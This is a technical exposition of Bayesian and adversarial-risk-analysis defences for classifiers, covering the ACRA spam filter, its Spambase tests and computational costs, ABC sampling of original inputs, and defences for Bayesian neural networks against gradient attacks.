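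To find a good variance, Naveiro and colleagues simulated spammers whose beliefs differed from the assumed ones by varying amounts. They compared their filter with a game-theoretic one that treats the assumed beliefs as exact. When the beliefs differed little, the two filters did about equally well if the defender had chosen a small variance, but a large variance made hers less accurate. When the beliefs differed a lot, the game-theoretic filter got worse and hers stayed accurate. Her filter kept this advantage when the deviations were drawn from a uniform distribution, so the advantage did not depend on the spammer following the Beta distribution she had assumed. In both tests, however, the spammer's beliefs still centred on her estimate, so neither test covers a spammer who overrates the filter on every message.

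### Alterations too numerous to list

Nobody can list every altered version of an image and compare them. The defender can instead take a search method that attackers use and make its behaviour random. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, do this with a single gradient step:

x' = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖ + η,

where L is the network's error, ‖∇ₓL‖ is the length of its gradient, and η is random noise with a normal distribution. The step has total length ε, however the change is spread over the pixels. Without η, each image would have exactly one altered version, with probability 1, as in a game with common knowledge. The noise gives some probability to its neighbours.

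For PGD, which takes many such steps, Gallego and colleagues make the size and number of the steps random. An attack with a few short steps can represent someone with little time or computing power, and one with many steps a determined opponent. The defender can also mix different kinds of attack. She gives each kind k a probability π_k, draws a kind, and runs it, so that

p(x'|x) = Σ_k π_k p_k(x'|x).

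Arce and colleagues tested a mixture that gives noise alone a probability of 0.4 and each of three kinds of gradient step a probability of 0.2. The first kind raises the network's ordinary error, the second uses a different measure of error from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and the third makes the network's predictions less certain. All three take one step with ε = 1, so they differ in the attacker's objective but not in the strength of the attack.

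Arce and colleagues also trained a second network to produce the attacks. It takes an image and its label and outputs a mean change and a spread for every pixel. These define a normal distribution from which they draw altered images. In each round of training, they adjust this network to increase the classifier's error and then train the classifier on the altered images. They say the approach makes no fixed assumption about the attacker's strategy, but it does assume, as minimax does, that he only wants to harm the defender, because the network learns to maximise her error. It doesn't take the attacker's own gains and costs into account.

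In Arce and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the share of unaltered training images mattered more than the kind of attack used to alter the rest. A classifier trained only on images altered by one noisy step recognised 84% of unaltered digits, while one trained on half unaltered images recognised 96%. When the attack network altered the training images, the figures were 59% and 96%. Against a 50-step PGD attack of length 2, the half-and-half classifier trained with the single step scored 67%, the one trained with the attack network scored 60%, and the mixture scored 70%. Arce and colleagues regard the results for the mixture and the attack network as support for diverse attacks, although the mixture's lead over the single step is smaller than the variation between test sets and the attack network did worse than either.

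The equal split was used for training, so a defender who wants a forecast would have to replace it with her own estimate of how often attackers strike. The gradient attacks also all assume that the attacker has access to her network. Limiting the length of the change is a convention, and Rios Insua and colleagues note calls for more realistic models of attack, such as patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker places in a scene.

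### Evidence about real attackers

Most of the numbers in these models are guesses, but a defender could estimate some of them from data, such as records of past incidents. These records usually contain only the altered message, x', and she also needs the original. Sometimes she can pair the two, for example when several messages advertise the same link and only some contain the innocent words. The records also depend on the filter she was running at the time. If it never counted "meeting" as a sign of honest mail, few spammers will have had a reason to use the word.

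A honeypot is a decoy, such as a mailbox that no real person uses, so nearly everything sent to it is spam. It collects messages that the defender's filter might have discarded. Rios Insua and colleagues distinguish indiscriminate attacks, which hit many defenders at random, from targeted ones, and a decoy mailbox mainly attracts the indiscriminate kind. The defender can also pay a red team to attack her own system. The team can give her the original message, the altered version, and the hours spent altering it, which the other sources lack. Those hours are evidence about c but only weak evidence about q, because she pays the team to attack, whereas a spammer may not find it worthwhile.

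The defender can use such data to correct the model without replacing it. Suppose her simulation gives q = 0.5 and she gives that estimate as much weight as 20 observations. She then finds 40 spam campaigns that began with "prize" alone, of which 12 added "meeting". Her new estimate is (10 + 12)/(20 + 40), or about 0.37. If she had initially treated every value of q as equally likely, it would be about 0.31.

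### Attackers who do not maximise

The simulation assumes that each attacker finds his best option. A real spammer may misjudge, or never compare the options. One remedy is to let him choose better options more often instead of always. In the small filter, the probability that he adds the word could be

1 / (1 + exp(−λ(s₁ − s₀ − c/g))),

where λ measures how reliably he follows his own interest. If he expects a rise of 0.5 and c/g lies anywhere from 0 to 0.5, a perfect maximiser always adds the word. With λ = 5, q falls to about 0.75. If c/g can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, q stays at 0.5 for every λ, because spammers who wrongly add the word balance those who wrongly leave it out.

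An earlier method, the Bayesian adversarial learning of Ye and Zhu (2018), models the attacker similarly. As Arce and colleagues describe it, the probability of an altered data set is proportional to exp(L − αc), where L is the defender's loss and α sets the weight of the attacker's cost c. The attacker therefore favours changes that cause large losses at low cost, but every change has some probability. Arce and colleagues prove that this attacker and the method's model of the learner cannot both come from one joint distribution. The fault is in the combination, so a defender can still use the formula by itself to predict attacks.

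Some attackers make no decision about the individual message. A spammer who buys ready-made software sends whatever it produces. Naveiro and colleagues mention random attacks and several attackers as possible extensions, and a mixture can cover both. Suppose half of the spammers weigh costs as before, with q = 0.5, 30% use software that always adds "meeting", and 20% never change anything. The overall share that adds "meeting" is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.55. Software users make up more than half of that share, and the defender only has to estimate how many there are, without modelling their costs and beliefs.

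## A spam filter that allows for manipulation

A defender with a model of the spammer can calculate p(x'|x, spam), the probability that the spammer would change a spam message x into x'. Naveiro and colleagues built these probabilities into a spam filter called ACRA, for adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis. ACRA is an operation-time defence, meaning that the defender trains an ordinary model on mail she assumes is unaltered and allows for the spammer only when a new message arrives.

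The ordinary model has to be generative, which means that it gives the probabilities p(x|spam) and p(x|legitimate) for every possible message x, including messages that never arrived. Naive Bayes does this by multiplying word rates, and Naveiro and colleagues used it in all their tests.

### From the observed message to its possible originals

The defender receives x' and wants the label ŷ with the highest expected utility, Σ_y u(ŷ, y) p(y|x'). By Bayes's rule, p(y|x') equals p(y) p(x'|y) divided by p(x'). The divisor is the same for either answer, so she can drop it and maximise

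Σ_y u(ŷ, y) p(y) p(x'|y).

Her training data do not give her p(x'|y). They tell her how often senders write a message x in the first place, which is p(x|y). To get from one to the other, she adds up every route by which mail with label y could reach her as x':

p(x'|y) = Σ_x Σ_a p(x'|x, a) p(a|x, y) p(x|y),

where a is an attack, such as adding the word "meeting". Naveiro and colleagues consider only attacks with a certain result, so p(x'|x, a) is 1 if a turns x into x' and 0 otherwise. What remains of the sum over a is p(x'|x, y), the probability that the sender picks the change that leads from x to x'.

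Senders of legitimate mail change nothing, so for them only x = x' remains and p(x'|legitimate) keeps the value it has in the ordinary filter. For spam, the defender replaces the ordinary value with

Σ_{x ∈ X'} p(x'|x, spam) p(x|spam),

where X' is the set of messages that could have become x', including x' itself. She blocks the message if this sum is greater than

t = [u(legitimate, legitimate) − u(spam, legitimate)] / [u(spam, spam) − u(legitimate, spam)] × p(legitimate) p(x'|legitimate) / p(spam).

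In the small mail filter, with equal costs, a message with both words has t = 0.6 × 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.225. The sum is 0.1 + 0.6q, so the defender blocks when q is above about 0.21, as before.

Suppose a word appears in 2% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. The ordinary filter treats it as ten-to-one evidence that a message is legitimate. If spammers add the word to a tenth of the messages that lack it, then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.8%, of the spam that arrives will contain it, and the evidence falls to about 1.7 to one. Words typical of legitimate mail are rare in spam, so even a small chance of tampering removes most of their value as evidence.

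### The test on Spambase

Naveiro and colleagues tested the filter on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. They trained on 75% of the messages and tested on the rest, over 100 random splits. The ordinary filter was naive Bayes with a blocking threshold that reflects the defender's utilities. The simulated spammer could add at most one of the 54 words to each spam message. He assumed that his chance of being blocked was exactly the value on which the defender had centred her distribution.

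With a utility of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake, the average results were:

| Filter and mail | Accuracy | Share of spam missed | Share of legitimate mail blocked | Mistakes per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | 0.886 | 0.185 | 0.068 | 114 |
| Ordinary filter, attacked mail | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.068 | 239 |
| ACRA, attacked mail | 0.919 | 0.177 | 0.019 | 81 |

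Adding one word raised the share of spam that the ordinary filter missed from under a fifth to a half. The share missed varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

The overview by Rios Insua and colleagues and the accepted 2019 text of the ACRA paper both give the share of legitimate mail that the ordinary filter blocked as 0.680. This must be a misplaced decimal point. Legitimate mail makes up 61% of Spambase, so a filter that blocked 68% of it could classify at most 59% of all messages correctly, even if it caught all the spam. The 2018 version of the paper gives 0.0677, which agrees with the reported accuracy both before and after the attack.

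### Different costs for lost mail

Naveiro and colleagues also tried three settings in which a correct answer was worth 1, a missed spam message −1, and a lost legitimate message −2, −5 or −10. The defender should then block a message only when the probability of spam is above 60%, 75% or about 85% respectively, compared with 50% in the earlier setting. They plot the results for the three settings but give exact figures only for the earlier one.

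The attack harmed the ordinary filter more as the penalty for blocking legitimate mail rose. A higher penalty raises the threshold for blocking, so the spammer's added word has to lower the spam probability by less. ACRA also missed more spam as the penalty rose, but it blocked less legitimate mail. Its overall accuracy stayed above 0.9. In the plots for all four settings, its accuracy and average utility were higher on attacked mail than the ordinary filter's were on unaltered mail.

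Naveiro and colleagues trace most of this surprising improvement to legitimate mail that happens to read like spam. In their model the cost of a word is small compared with the gain from delivery, so a spammer almost never sends his message unchanged. If a message full of spam words arrives without any sign of disguise, the defender concludes that no spammer sent it. The same reasoning applies to the small mail filter. Out of every 100 incoming messages, 24(1 − q) are spam with "prize" alone and 3 are legitimate messages with "prize" alone, so a defender who puts q above 0.875 should deliver messages of this kind.

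They also cite Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who explained a similar effect in 2015 by arguing that allowing for an adversary acts as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. This explanation seems weaker here because ACRA uses the same fitted word rates as the ordinary filter and changes only what the defender does with them.

The gain on legitimate mail depends on spammers altering their messages. Suppose the defender with the small filter believes that q is 1 and delivers every message with "prize" alone. If only half of the spammers have learned the trick, 12 of every 100 incoming messages are undisguised spam that gets through, all of which the ordinary filter would have caught. Naveiro and colleagues ran ACRA only on mail that their simulated spammer had already attacked. Their comparison with unaltered mail is therefore between ACRA on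 attacked messages and the ordinary filter on clean ones, so the claim in the 2018 version that ACRA beats naive Bayes "both in clean and tainted test sets" is too strong. A defender who expects some spammers not to alter their messages could include them in the attack distribution, which would restore some weight to undisguised spam, but Naveiro and colleagues did not test this.

### Wider uncertainty and a different spammer

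The defender's uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs makes her filter somewhat less accurate, even when her central guess is right. As Naveiro and colleagues widened her distribution over those beliefs from 1% to 90% of its cap, ACRA missed more spam and blocked more legitimate mail. With a wide distribution, the simulated spammers spread their choices over many words, so the defender is less able to tell which original message a spammer altered.

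When the spammer's beliefs differed from the defender's guess, ACRA's accuracy stayed above 0.89 for every tested combination of her uncertainty and his deviation if the deviations came from a Beta distribution, and above 0.87 if they came from a uniform distribution. The ordinary filter's accuracy under attack was 0.761. The spammer in these tests still had the gains, costs and attitude to risk that the defender expected, and he still added at most one word. The tests therefore support the claim that ACRA tolerates errors about the spammer's beliefs, but they don't cover errors in the defender's list of changes he can make. If he makes a change that isn't on the list, her model gives it zero probability, and the filter treats the altered message as the original.

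The simulated spammer also never studied the finished filter. His estimate of the chance of being blocked gave full weight to every possible original message, while ACRA weights each one by the probability that he would change it into the message received, so the two can differ on the same message. A spammer who knew this could look for messages that are suspicious by his estimate but that ACRA delivers.

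### The cost of each decision

To classify a message, the defender considers every original it could have come from. For each one, she simulates K spammers, each of whom compares all the versions he could send. The total computation is K times the number of possible originals times the computation for one simulated decision. If spammers could add and delete words freely, a message in a 54-word vocabulary would have 2^54, or about 18 quadrillion, possible originals.

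A limit on the number of added words shrinks this a great deal, but the work still grows quickly with the limit. For a message that contains 20 of the 54 words, with K = 1,000 as in the tests, it comes to:

| Words the spammer may add | Possible originals | Versions compared, over all simulated spammers |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 21 | 755,000 |
| up to 2 | 211 | 140 million |
| up to 3 | 1,351 | 11.3 billion |

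Naveiro and colleagues state that with n words and up to k insertions, the number of originals grows as n^k. The number of versions each spammer compares grows at the same rate, so the total work grows roughly as n^(2k).

The simplest way to reduce computing time is to assume that spammers can make fewer changes, for example that they cannot use certain words. The other shortcuts approximate the calculation without adding assumptions about the attacker.

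One of them samples the originals. Drawing messages at random from all possible spam would be wasteful, because almost none of them could have become x'. The defender instead draws only from X', picking each original in proportion to its probability under spam. Let Q be the total probability of X' under spam, that is, the sum of p(x|spam) over its members. With N sampled originals x₁, …, x_N, she estimates the sum in her rule as

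I = (Q/N) Σ_n p(x'|x_n, spam).

In the small filter, Q is 0.7 for a message x' with both words. On average, six draws in seven give "prize" alone, which becomes x' with probability q, and one in seven gives x', which stays unchanged with probability 1. The expected average is therefore (6q + 1)/7, and multiplying it by 0.7 gives 0.1 + 0.6q. The amount of computation now depends on the number of draws N, which the defender chooses, instead of on the number of possible originals.

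She can also stop sampling early. After each draw she computes a margin Δ for the uncertainty in her estimate, and she blocks the message as soon as I − 2Δ is above the threshold t. Messages that look legitimate never meet this condition, so they always use the full sample.

The paper's printed formula for Δ gives the standard deviation of the individual terms, when it should give the standard error of their average, which is smaller by a factor of √N. In the small filter with q = 0.5 and equal costs, the sum for a message with both words is 0.4, above the threshold of 0.225, so the defender should block it. But the terms have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so I − 2Δ settles near 0.16, and under the printed rule she would deliver the message however many originals she sampled. Dividing Δ by √N removes the error.

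Naveiro and colleagues measured what sampling costs in accuracy and saves in time, with N set to a fraction of the number of originals. The speed-up is the running time of the full calculation divided by that of the sampled one:

| Sample, as a fraction of the originals | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | Mean speed-up | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 0.919 | 0.177 | 0.019 | 1 | 1 |
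| 0.75 | 0.912 | 0.174 | 0.032 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.905 | 0.199 | 0.027 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.885 | 0.260 | 0.021 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.841 | 0.370 | 0.016 | not given | not given |

The means are higher than the medians because early stopping lets a few messages be processed very quickly. With small samples, the defender's added errors are mostly missed spam, which fits a rule that blocks a message only when the estimate exceeds the threshold by a margin and otherwise delivers it. Even with a tenth of the originals, ACRA was more accurate under attack than the ordinary filter.

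The defender can also split the sampled terms among processors, since the terms are independent. With 16 processor cores, half of the originals and no early stopping, this made the filter about 4.9 times as fast on average. Naveiro and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, simulating the spammers thoroughly for a few pairs of x and x', fitting a regression to the results, and using its predictions for all other pairs. They report only relative speeds, not the time taken per message, so it is hard to judge their statement that the filter is ready for operational use.

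### Two added words and two other collections

The sampled version with half of the originals was fast enough for a test in which the spammer could add two words. Naveiro and colleagues ran it on Spambase and two more collections, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. Ling-Spam is the linguistics mailing list that Dalvi and colleagues had used. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of spam missed.

| Collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, attacked mail | ACRA, attacked mail |
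|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.887 / 0.187 | 0.724 / 0.601 | 0.904 / 0.187 |
| Enron-Spam | 0.721 / 0.268 | 0.534 / 1.000 | 0.824 / 0.305 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.957 / 0.058 | 0.800 / 1.000 | 0.958 / 0.057 |

Two words were enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter in two of the three collections. ACRA recovered all the lost accuracy on Ling-Spam and more than was lost on the other two. On Enron-Spam, it still missed more spam than the ordinary filter had before the attack, but it was more accurate overall because it blocked 13% of legitimate mail instead of 28%.

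The ordinary filter performed poorly on Enron-Spam. The printed error rates imply that about a quarter of that mail was spam, so delivering everything would have been about 75% accurate, better than the ordinary filter on unaltered mail. ACRA's accuracy of 0.824 improves on having no filter, but by much less than the comparison with 0.534 suggests.

### Two classes, a generative model and a short list of changes

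Naveiro and colleagues worked with two labels and an attacker who alters only one kind of mail, but the rule extends easily. If a rival also tampers with legitimate messages so that the filter will block them, the defender replaces p(x'|legitimate) with a sum over possible originals too. With many labels, she needs such a sum for every label that the attacker alters, and a model of which wrong labels he wants the classifier to choose. Naveiro and colleagues warn that an attacker could easily exploit the common shortcut of splitting a problem with many labels into several two-way choices.

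The method also depends on clean training data. Any archive of spam collected while filters were in use probably contains messages that spammers had already disguised. A defender who treats these as originals will allow for some of the tampering twice.

The harder restrictions are the generative model and the short list of changes. The defender needs p(x|spam) for each possible original, and naive Bayes makes this easy to compute by wrongly treating words as independent. Naveiro and colleagues suggest variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn to generate data, as a richer alternative, and they would also like to extend the method to classifiers based on neural networks. Most such classifiers give only p(y|x), the probability of a label for a given input, and for images no list of possible originals could be complete. The defender can still average such a classifier's predictions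 over possible originals if she can sample those originals with the right probabilities.

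## Estimating the original input by simulation

The operation-time defence of Gallego and colleagues works with any classifier that gives p(y|x). When an input x' arrives, the defender simulates original inputs that could have been altered to produce it and averages the classifier's outputs over them. Gallego and colleagues first described the method in the preprint *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*, and *Statistical Science* published a later version in 2024.

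### Averaging over likely originals

The defender picks the label ŷ that maximises

Σ_y u(ŷ, y) ∫ p(y|x) p(x|x') dx.

The distribution over originals, p(x|x'), is proportional to p(x) p(x'|x). An original is therefore likely if such inputs are common and attackers would often turn them into x'. Computing the integral exactly is usually impossible, so she draws N originals x₁, …, x_N from p(x|x') and uses

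p(y|x') ≈ (1/N) Σ_n p(y|x_n).

In the small mail filter example, suppose half of the spammers add "meeting" to a "prize" message, so q = 0.5, and a message arrives with both words. Out of every 100 incoming messages, 25 contain both words. Twelve of these began as spam with "prize" alone, a share of 0.48, and the other 13 had both words from the start. The ordinary filter gives a spam probability of 0.89 to "prize" alone and 0.31 to both words. Weighted by 0.48 and 0.52, these average 0.59. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the defender now blocks a message that the ordinary filter would deliver.

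### Drawing originals by trial and error

The defender can rarely write down p(x|x'), but she can sample from it if she has clean data and a model of the attacker. She repeats four steps:

1. Draw an unaltered input x, for example at random from the clean training data.
2. Draw a label y for it, because what an attacker does depends on whether the item is malicious.
3. Draw the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs from her distributions, and find the version x̃' that he would send.
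4. Keep x if x̃' is identical to x', and otherwise discard it.

Step 1 draws each original x with probability p(x), and step 4 keeps it with probability p(x'|x). The originals she keeps therefore occur in proportion to p(x) p(x'|x), as Bayes' rule requires. In the mail example, a thousand rounds would leave 250 originals on average, 120 with "prize" alone and 130 with both words.

This saves some of the work in ACRA, where the defender simulated 1,000 spammers for each possible original. Here she simulates one attacker per draw, because repeating the draws averages over her uncertainty about both the attacker and the original. She also doesn't need a list of the possible originals or a formula for how common each one is.

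The disadvantage is that she throws away many draws. She keeps a draw only when the simulated input matches x' exactly, which happens one time in four for a message with both words. Exact matches quickly become rare as the number of features grows. Suppose an input has 76 yes-or-no features, and a simulated input agrees with the observed one on each feature 90% of the time, independently of the others. All 76 then agree about once in 3,000 draws, or once in 23 million if the agreement on each feature is 80%.

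Even at 90%, a defender who wants 1,000 originals has to simulate about three million attackers. If each attacker may change one feature, he has 77 versions to compare, so classifying a single input takes about 230 million predictions. The first three steps don't depend on the observed x', so she could run the simulation once, store every x with its x̃', and look up the matches when an input arrives. She would have to rerun the simulation whenever she changed her model of the attacker.

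If the defender picks originals from an archive of 10,000 stored files, she can never find one that is missing from it, however long she runs the simulation. With 76 features, the true original of a new file may well be missing. She would then need a model that generates new inputs, such as the generative models that ACRA relied on.

### Accepting near matches

Gallego and colleagues address the shortage of matches with approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which statisticians use when they can simulate data from a model but cannot compute how probable the data are. *An effective likelihood-free approximate computing method with statistical inferential guarantees* sets out the standard procedure. The analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data with it, and accepts the value with a probability that depends on how far a summary of the simulated data is from the same summary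 of the real data. In the defender's version, the original input replaces the parameter and the simulated attack replaces the model.

She chooses a distance φ, a tolerance δ and a summary s, which reduces an input to a few numbers. She then keeps x if

φ(s(x'), s(x̃')) ≤ δ.

If δ is zero and s leaves the input as it is, this is the exact method again. For yes-or-no features, a natural distance is the number of features on which two inputs differ. Under the same assumptions about agreement as before, allowing a few differences among the 76 features gives:

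| Features that may differ | Matches if each feature agrees 90% of the time | Matches if each feature agrees 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 23 million |
| 1 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 2 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 117,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 18,000 |

A wider tolerance gives more matches, but they may be matches to the wrong input. An attacker may change only one or two features, so a tolerance of that size can hide the attack. In the mail example, a defender who lets one word differ would also match a message containing both "prize" and "meeting" to arrivals with only one of them. She would keep 74 of every 100 simulated arrivals, of which 32 are spam. Her estimate of the probability of spam would drop to 0.43, and she would deliver the message.

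Instead of fixing a tolerance, the defender can keep a fixed share of the simulations, choosing those closest to the observed input. sbi, a software library for inference by simulation, offers both options. Keeping the closest 1% always produces a sample, even when no simulation resembles the observed input. In the case of 80% agreement, about nine in ten of the inputs she kept would differ from the observed one on six or more features. She should therefore check the distances before trusting the average.

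A good summary can reduce the number of features that have to match without losing what matters for the label. Which summary is good depends on the attack. If the defender of the mail filter compares messages only by whether they contain "prize", she matches 40 of every 100 arrivals, and 28 of these are spam. Her estimate is 0.70 for every value of q, because she has discarded the one feature that spammers can change. She no longer needs a model of the spammer, but if the two mistakes are equally bad, she is back to the strict filter, which blocks every message containing "prize". A real defender has hundreds of possible summaries and no such simple way to choose. sbi can use some of the simulations to fit a regression that constructs summaries, a technique that Paul Fearnhead and Dennis Prangle published in 2012.

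These difficulties limit the method to fairly small problems. Gallego and colleagues propose ABC as an initial procedure and recommend a training-time defence for large problems.

### Dependence on the attacker model

Without a model of the attacker, a defender could give equal weight to every input that could have become the observed one, but this achieves little when there are many features. Suppose a malware detector uses 76 yes-or-no features of a file, and an attacker may have changed one of them. The observed file has 77 possible originals, including itself, so the true one gets a weight of 1.3%. If the classifier gives the true original an 89% probability of being malicious and the other 76 candidates 31% each, the equally weighted average is 32%, almost the same as the probability for the observed file. To do better, the defender has to know which features attackers tend to change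 and which originals are common.

Each additional change the attacker can make enlarges the defender's search. If the attacker can alter up to four of the 76 features, a file has about 1.36 million possible originals.

A wrong model of the attacker can do a lot of harm, because step 3 can only produce attacks that the defender has thought of. Suppose that the spammers in the mail example stop adding "meeting", and half of those with a "prize" message misspell "prize", so the filter finds neither word in their messages. Out of every 100 incoming messages, 20 spam messages and 18 legitimate ones now look like this, so the defender should block them if the two mistakes are equally bad. If her simulated spammers only add words, the only originals she finds are messages that had neither word to begin with. She then puts the probability of spam at 8 in 26, or 31%, and delivers them all. The simulation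 runs normally and finds plenty of matches, so she has no sign that the model is wrong.

### Results on spam

Naveiro's *Adversarial ML*, an undated set of slides on the group's joint work, gives results for the method on Spambase with four kinds of classifier. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of spam, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which classifies a message by a series of yes-or-no questions. The attacker inserted innocent words, as in the ACRA tests. Naveiro does not report how closely the defender's model matched this attacker, so the results cannot show how much a wrong model would reduce performance.

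| Classifier | Unaltered mail | Attacked mail, no defence | Attacked mail, operation-time defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.891 | 0.774 | 0.924 |
| Logistic regression | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.917 |
| Neural network | 0.905 | 0.764 | 0.811 |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.663 | 0.820 |

The defence helped all four classifiers, recovering almost all of the accuracy that logistic regression had lost, a little over half for the random forest and a third for the neural network. The random forest was the best classifier on unaltered mail, but under attack it was hardly better than delivering every message, which would be right for 61% of Spambase. A defender who expects tampering would do better with naive Bayes, although it was the worst of the four on unaltered mail. She should compare classifiers after protecting them, because accuracy on clean data can be a poor guide.

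### The alteration as evidence

The averaging rule has an error that more simulation cannot remove. When q = 0.5, 25 of every 100 messages arrive with both words. Of these, 12 are altered spam, 4 are spam that originally had both words, and 9 are legitimate, so the probability of spam is 16/25, or 0.64. ACRA's exact rule for generative classifiers also gives 0.64, but the averaging rule gives 0.59.

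The difference comes from the 12 altered messages. The averaging rule assigns them the ordinary filter's spam probability for "prize" alone, which is 0.89 because some legitimate messages also contain only that word. But nobody alters legitimate mail. If a message began with "prize" alone and arrived with both words, a spammer must have sent it, and the probability of spam is 1. With this correction the average becomes

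0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 0.31 = 0.64.

In general, the correct calculation is

p(y|x') = ∫ p(y|x, x') p(x|x') dx,

and the averaging rule replaces p(y|x, x') with p(y|x). This would be right if an attacker treated an input in the same way whatever its label, since the change would then give no further information about the label. It is wrong for integrity violations, where only the senders of malicious items have a reason to change them. The error is small if the classifier is already almost certain about the label of each original, because the alteration then has little to add.

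In the mail example, the error can change the defender's decision. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a lost legitimate message −2, so that she should block a message when its probability of being spam is above 60%. With the correct probability of 0.64, she blocks the message and her expected utility is −0.08. With the erroneous estimate of 0.59, she delivers it and her true expected utility is −0.28.

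The averaging rule also errs in the other direction when a message shows no sign of tampering. A message that arrives with "prize" alone must have started that way, so the rule returns the ordinary filter's 0.89 for every q. But if 90% of the spammers add "meeting", only 2.4 of every 100 incoming messages are undisguised "prize" spam, against 3 legitimate messages with "prize" alone. The correct probability is 0.44, so the defender should deliver the message if the two mistakes are equally bad. ACRA's exact rule gives this answer because it weights each possible original by the probability that a spammer would turn it into the message received. This rule may also explain why naive Bayes was the only classifier in Naveiro's slides that did better under attack with the defence than on unaltered mail.

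The defender can correct the error without any further simulation. In step 2 she draws a label for each original so that she can simulate the attacker, but in step 4 she keeps only x. If she also keeps the label, the share of spam among the kept draws estimates p(spam|x') directly. In the mail example, a thousand draws would leave on average 160 spam messages and 90 legitimate ones, which gives an estimate of 0.64.

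Naveiro presents the averaging rule in his slides without this correction. In the abstract of the version they published in 2024, Gallego and colleagues call sampling from the distribution over original inputs a key ingredient. Both the averaging rule and the corrected calculation can use these samples.

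## Averaging over possible original inputs in neural networks

Searching for simulated attacks that match the observed input is infeasible for images, even ones as small as a handwritten digit. Arce and colleagues instead treat every training image as a possible original and weight it by the probability that an attacker would have turned it into the image the defender received.

They apply this to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their parameters β instead of single values. The defender trains such a network on clean data T, draws S sets of parameters β₁, …, β_S from an approximation to the posterior p(β|T), and averages the predictions of the S resulting networks.

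### Weighting the training images

With N training images x₁, …, x_N, the prediction for an observed image x' is

p(y|x', T) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s Σ_i w_si p(y|x_i, β_s), where w_si = p(x'|x_i, β_s) / Σ_k p(x'|x_k, β_s).

For each sampled network, the weights w_si add up to 1 over the training images. The attack probability depends on β_s because an attacker who can see a network uses its gradients.

If the attack is a single gradient step plus normal noise, the probability p(x'|x_i, β_s) is proportional to exp(−‖x' − a_si‖² / 2σ²), where a_si is the image that the step produces from x_i before the noise is added, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. A training image therefore gets a large weight if attacking it would have produced an image close to x'.

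The choice of σ strongly affects how much weight each possible original receives. Suppose two training images have attacked versions at distances 5 and 6 from x'. With σ = 2, the nearer one gets about four times the weight of the other. With σ = 0.5, it gets 3.6 billion times the weight, so the average over possible originals depends almost entirely on that one image. This may be why the offline version of the defence was often confidently wrong in Arce and colleagues' tests.

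The formula also makes little use of what the networks have learned. It applies them only to training images, whose labels the defender already knows, so the result is close to a vote among the training images nearest to x'. This happens because Arce and colleagues use the training set in place of p(x), the distribution of all possible images. A generative model that produces new images would avoid this problem. Arce and colleagues also assume that the label depends only on the original image, so the rule has the error described earlier when attackers alter only some classes.

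### Keeping the networks' weights equal or updating them

The formula above is the offline version of the defence. It gives every sampled network the same weight, 1/S, because it assumes that one new input carries almost no information about β. The online version drops this assumption. It weights each network by

L_s = Σ_i p(x'|x_i, β_s),

which measures how well that network explains the arrival of x', given the defender's model of the attack. Suppose there are two networks, with L₁ = 0.09 and L₂ = 0.01. After averaging over possible originals, the first gives a 90% probability that the digit is a 2, and the second gives 30%. The offline prediction is 60%, and the online one is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%.

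If the attack does not depend on the network, L_s is the same for every s and the two versions agree. The update therefore matters only for attackers who use the model, and for them it rests on the doubtful assumption that the attacker computes gradients from β, the true parameters that produce the labels in the probability model. A real attacker computes gradients from the system the defender runs, perhaps the average of all S networks. If x' best fits the gradients of the first network, that is therefore little reason to trust that network's labels more.

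### A case with exact answers

Arce and colleagues use an example with a single number as input to prove that operation-time and training-time defences give different predictions. Suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker produces x' by adding normal noise with the same mean and variance. The label y is βx plus normal noise of variance 1.

Half of the variance of x' comes from x, so the defender's best guess for the original input x is x'/2, with a remaining variance of 0.5. If she observes x' = 2, her best guess is 1. Suppose she has so much clean training data that she knows β = 1. Her operation-time prediction for y then has mean 1 and variance 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, where the 1 comes from the label noise and the 0.5 from her uncertainty about x.

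A training-time defence models the attack during training by treating each label as if it came from an altered version of the training input. This gives the label mean βx and variance 1 + β². But the training data are clean, and their labels vary less than this, so the fitted β is smaller. It solves β³ + β² = 1 and is about 0.755. For an observed input x' = 2, the defender applies this value directly and predicts 1.51, with variance 1.

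Arce and colleagues' own proof uses a single training example and compares the variances of the training-time and operation-time predictions. At x' = 0, the training-time prediction has variance 1, all from label noise, while the operation-time prediction has a larger variance because the original input may not have been 0.

To fit real networks, they take a shortcut and average the logarithm of the label's probability over possible alterations, instead of the probability itself. In this example, the shortcut gives β = 0.5. The table compares the defences, with the errors averaged over all inputs.

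| Defence | Prediction at x' = 2 | Stated variance | Squared error, altered inputs | Squared error, unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Operation-time | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Training-time, exact | 1.51 | 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| Training-time, with shortcut | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

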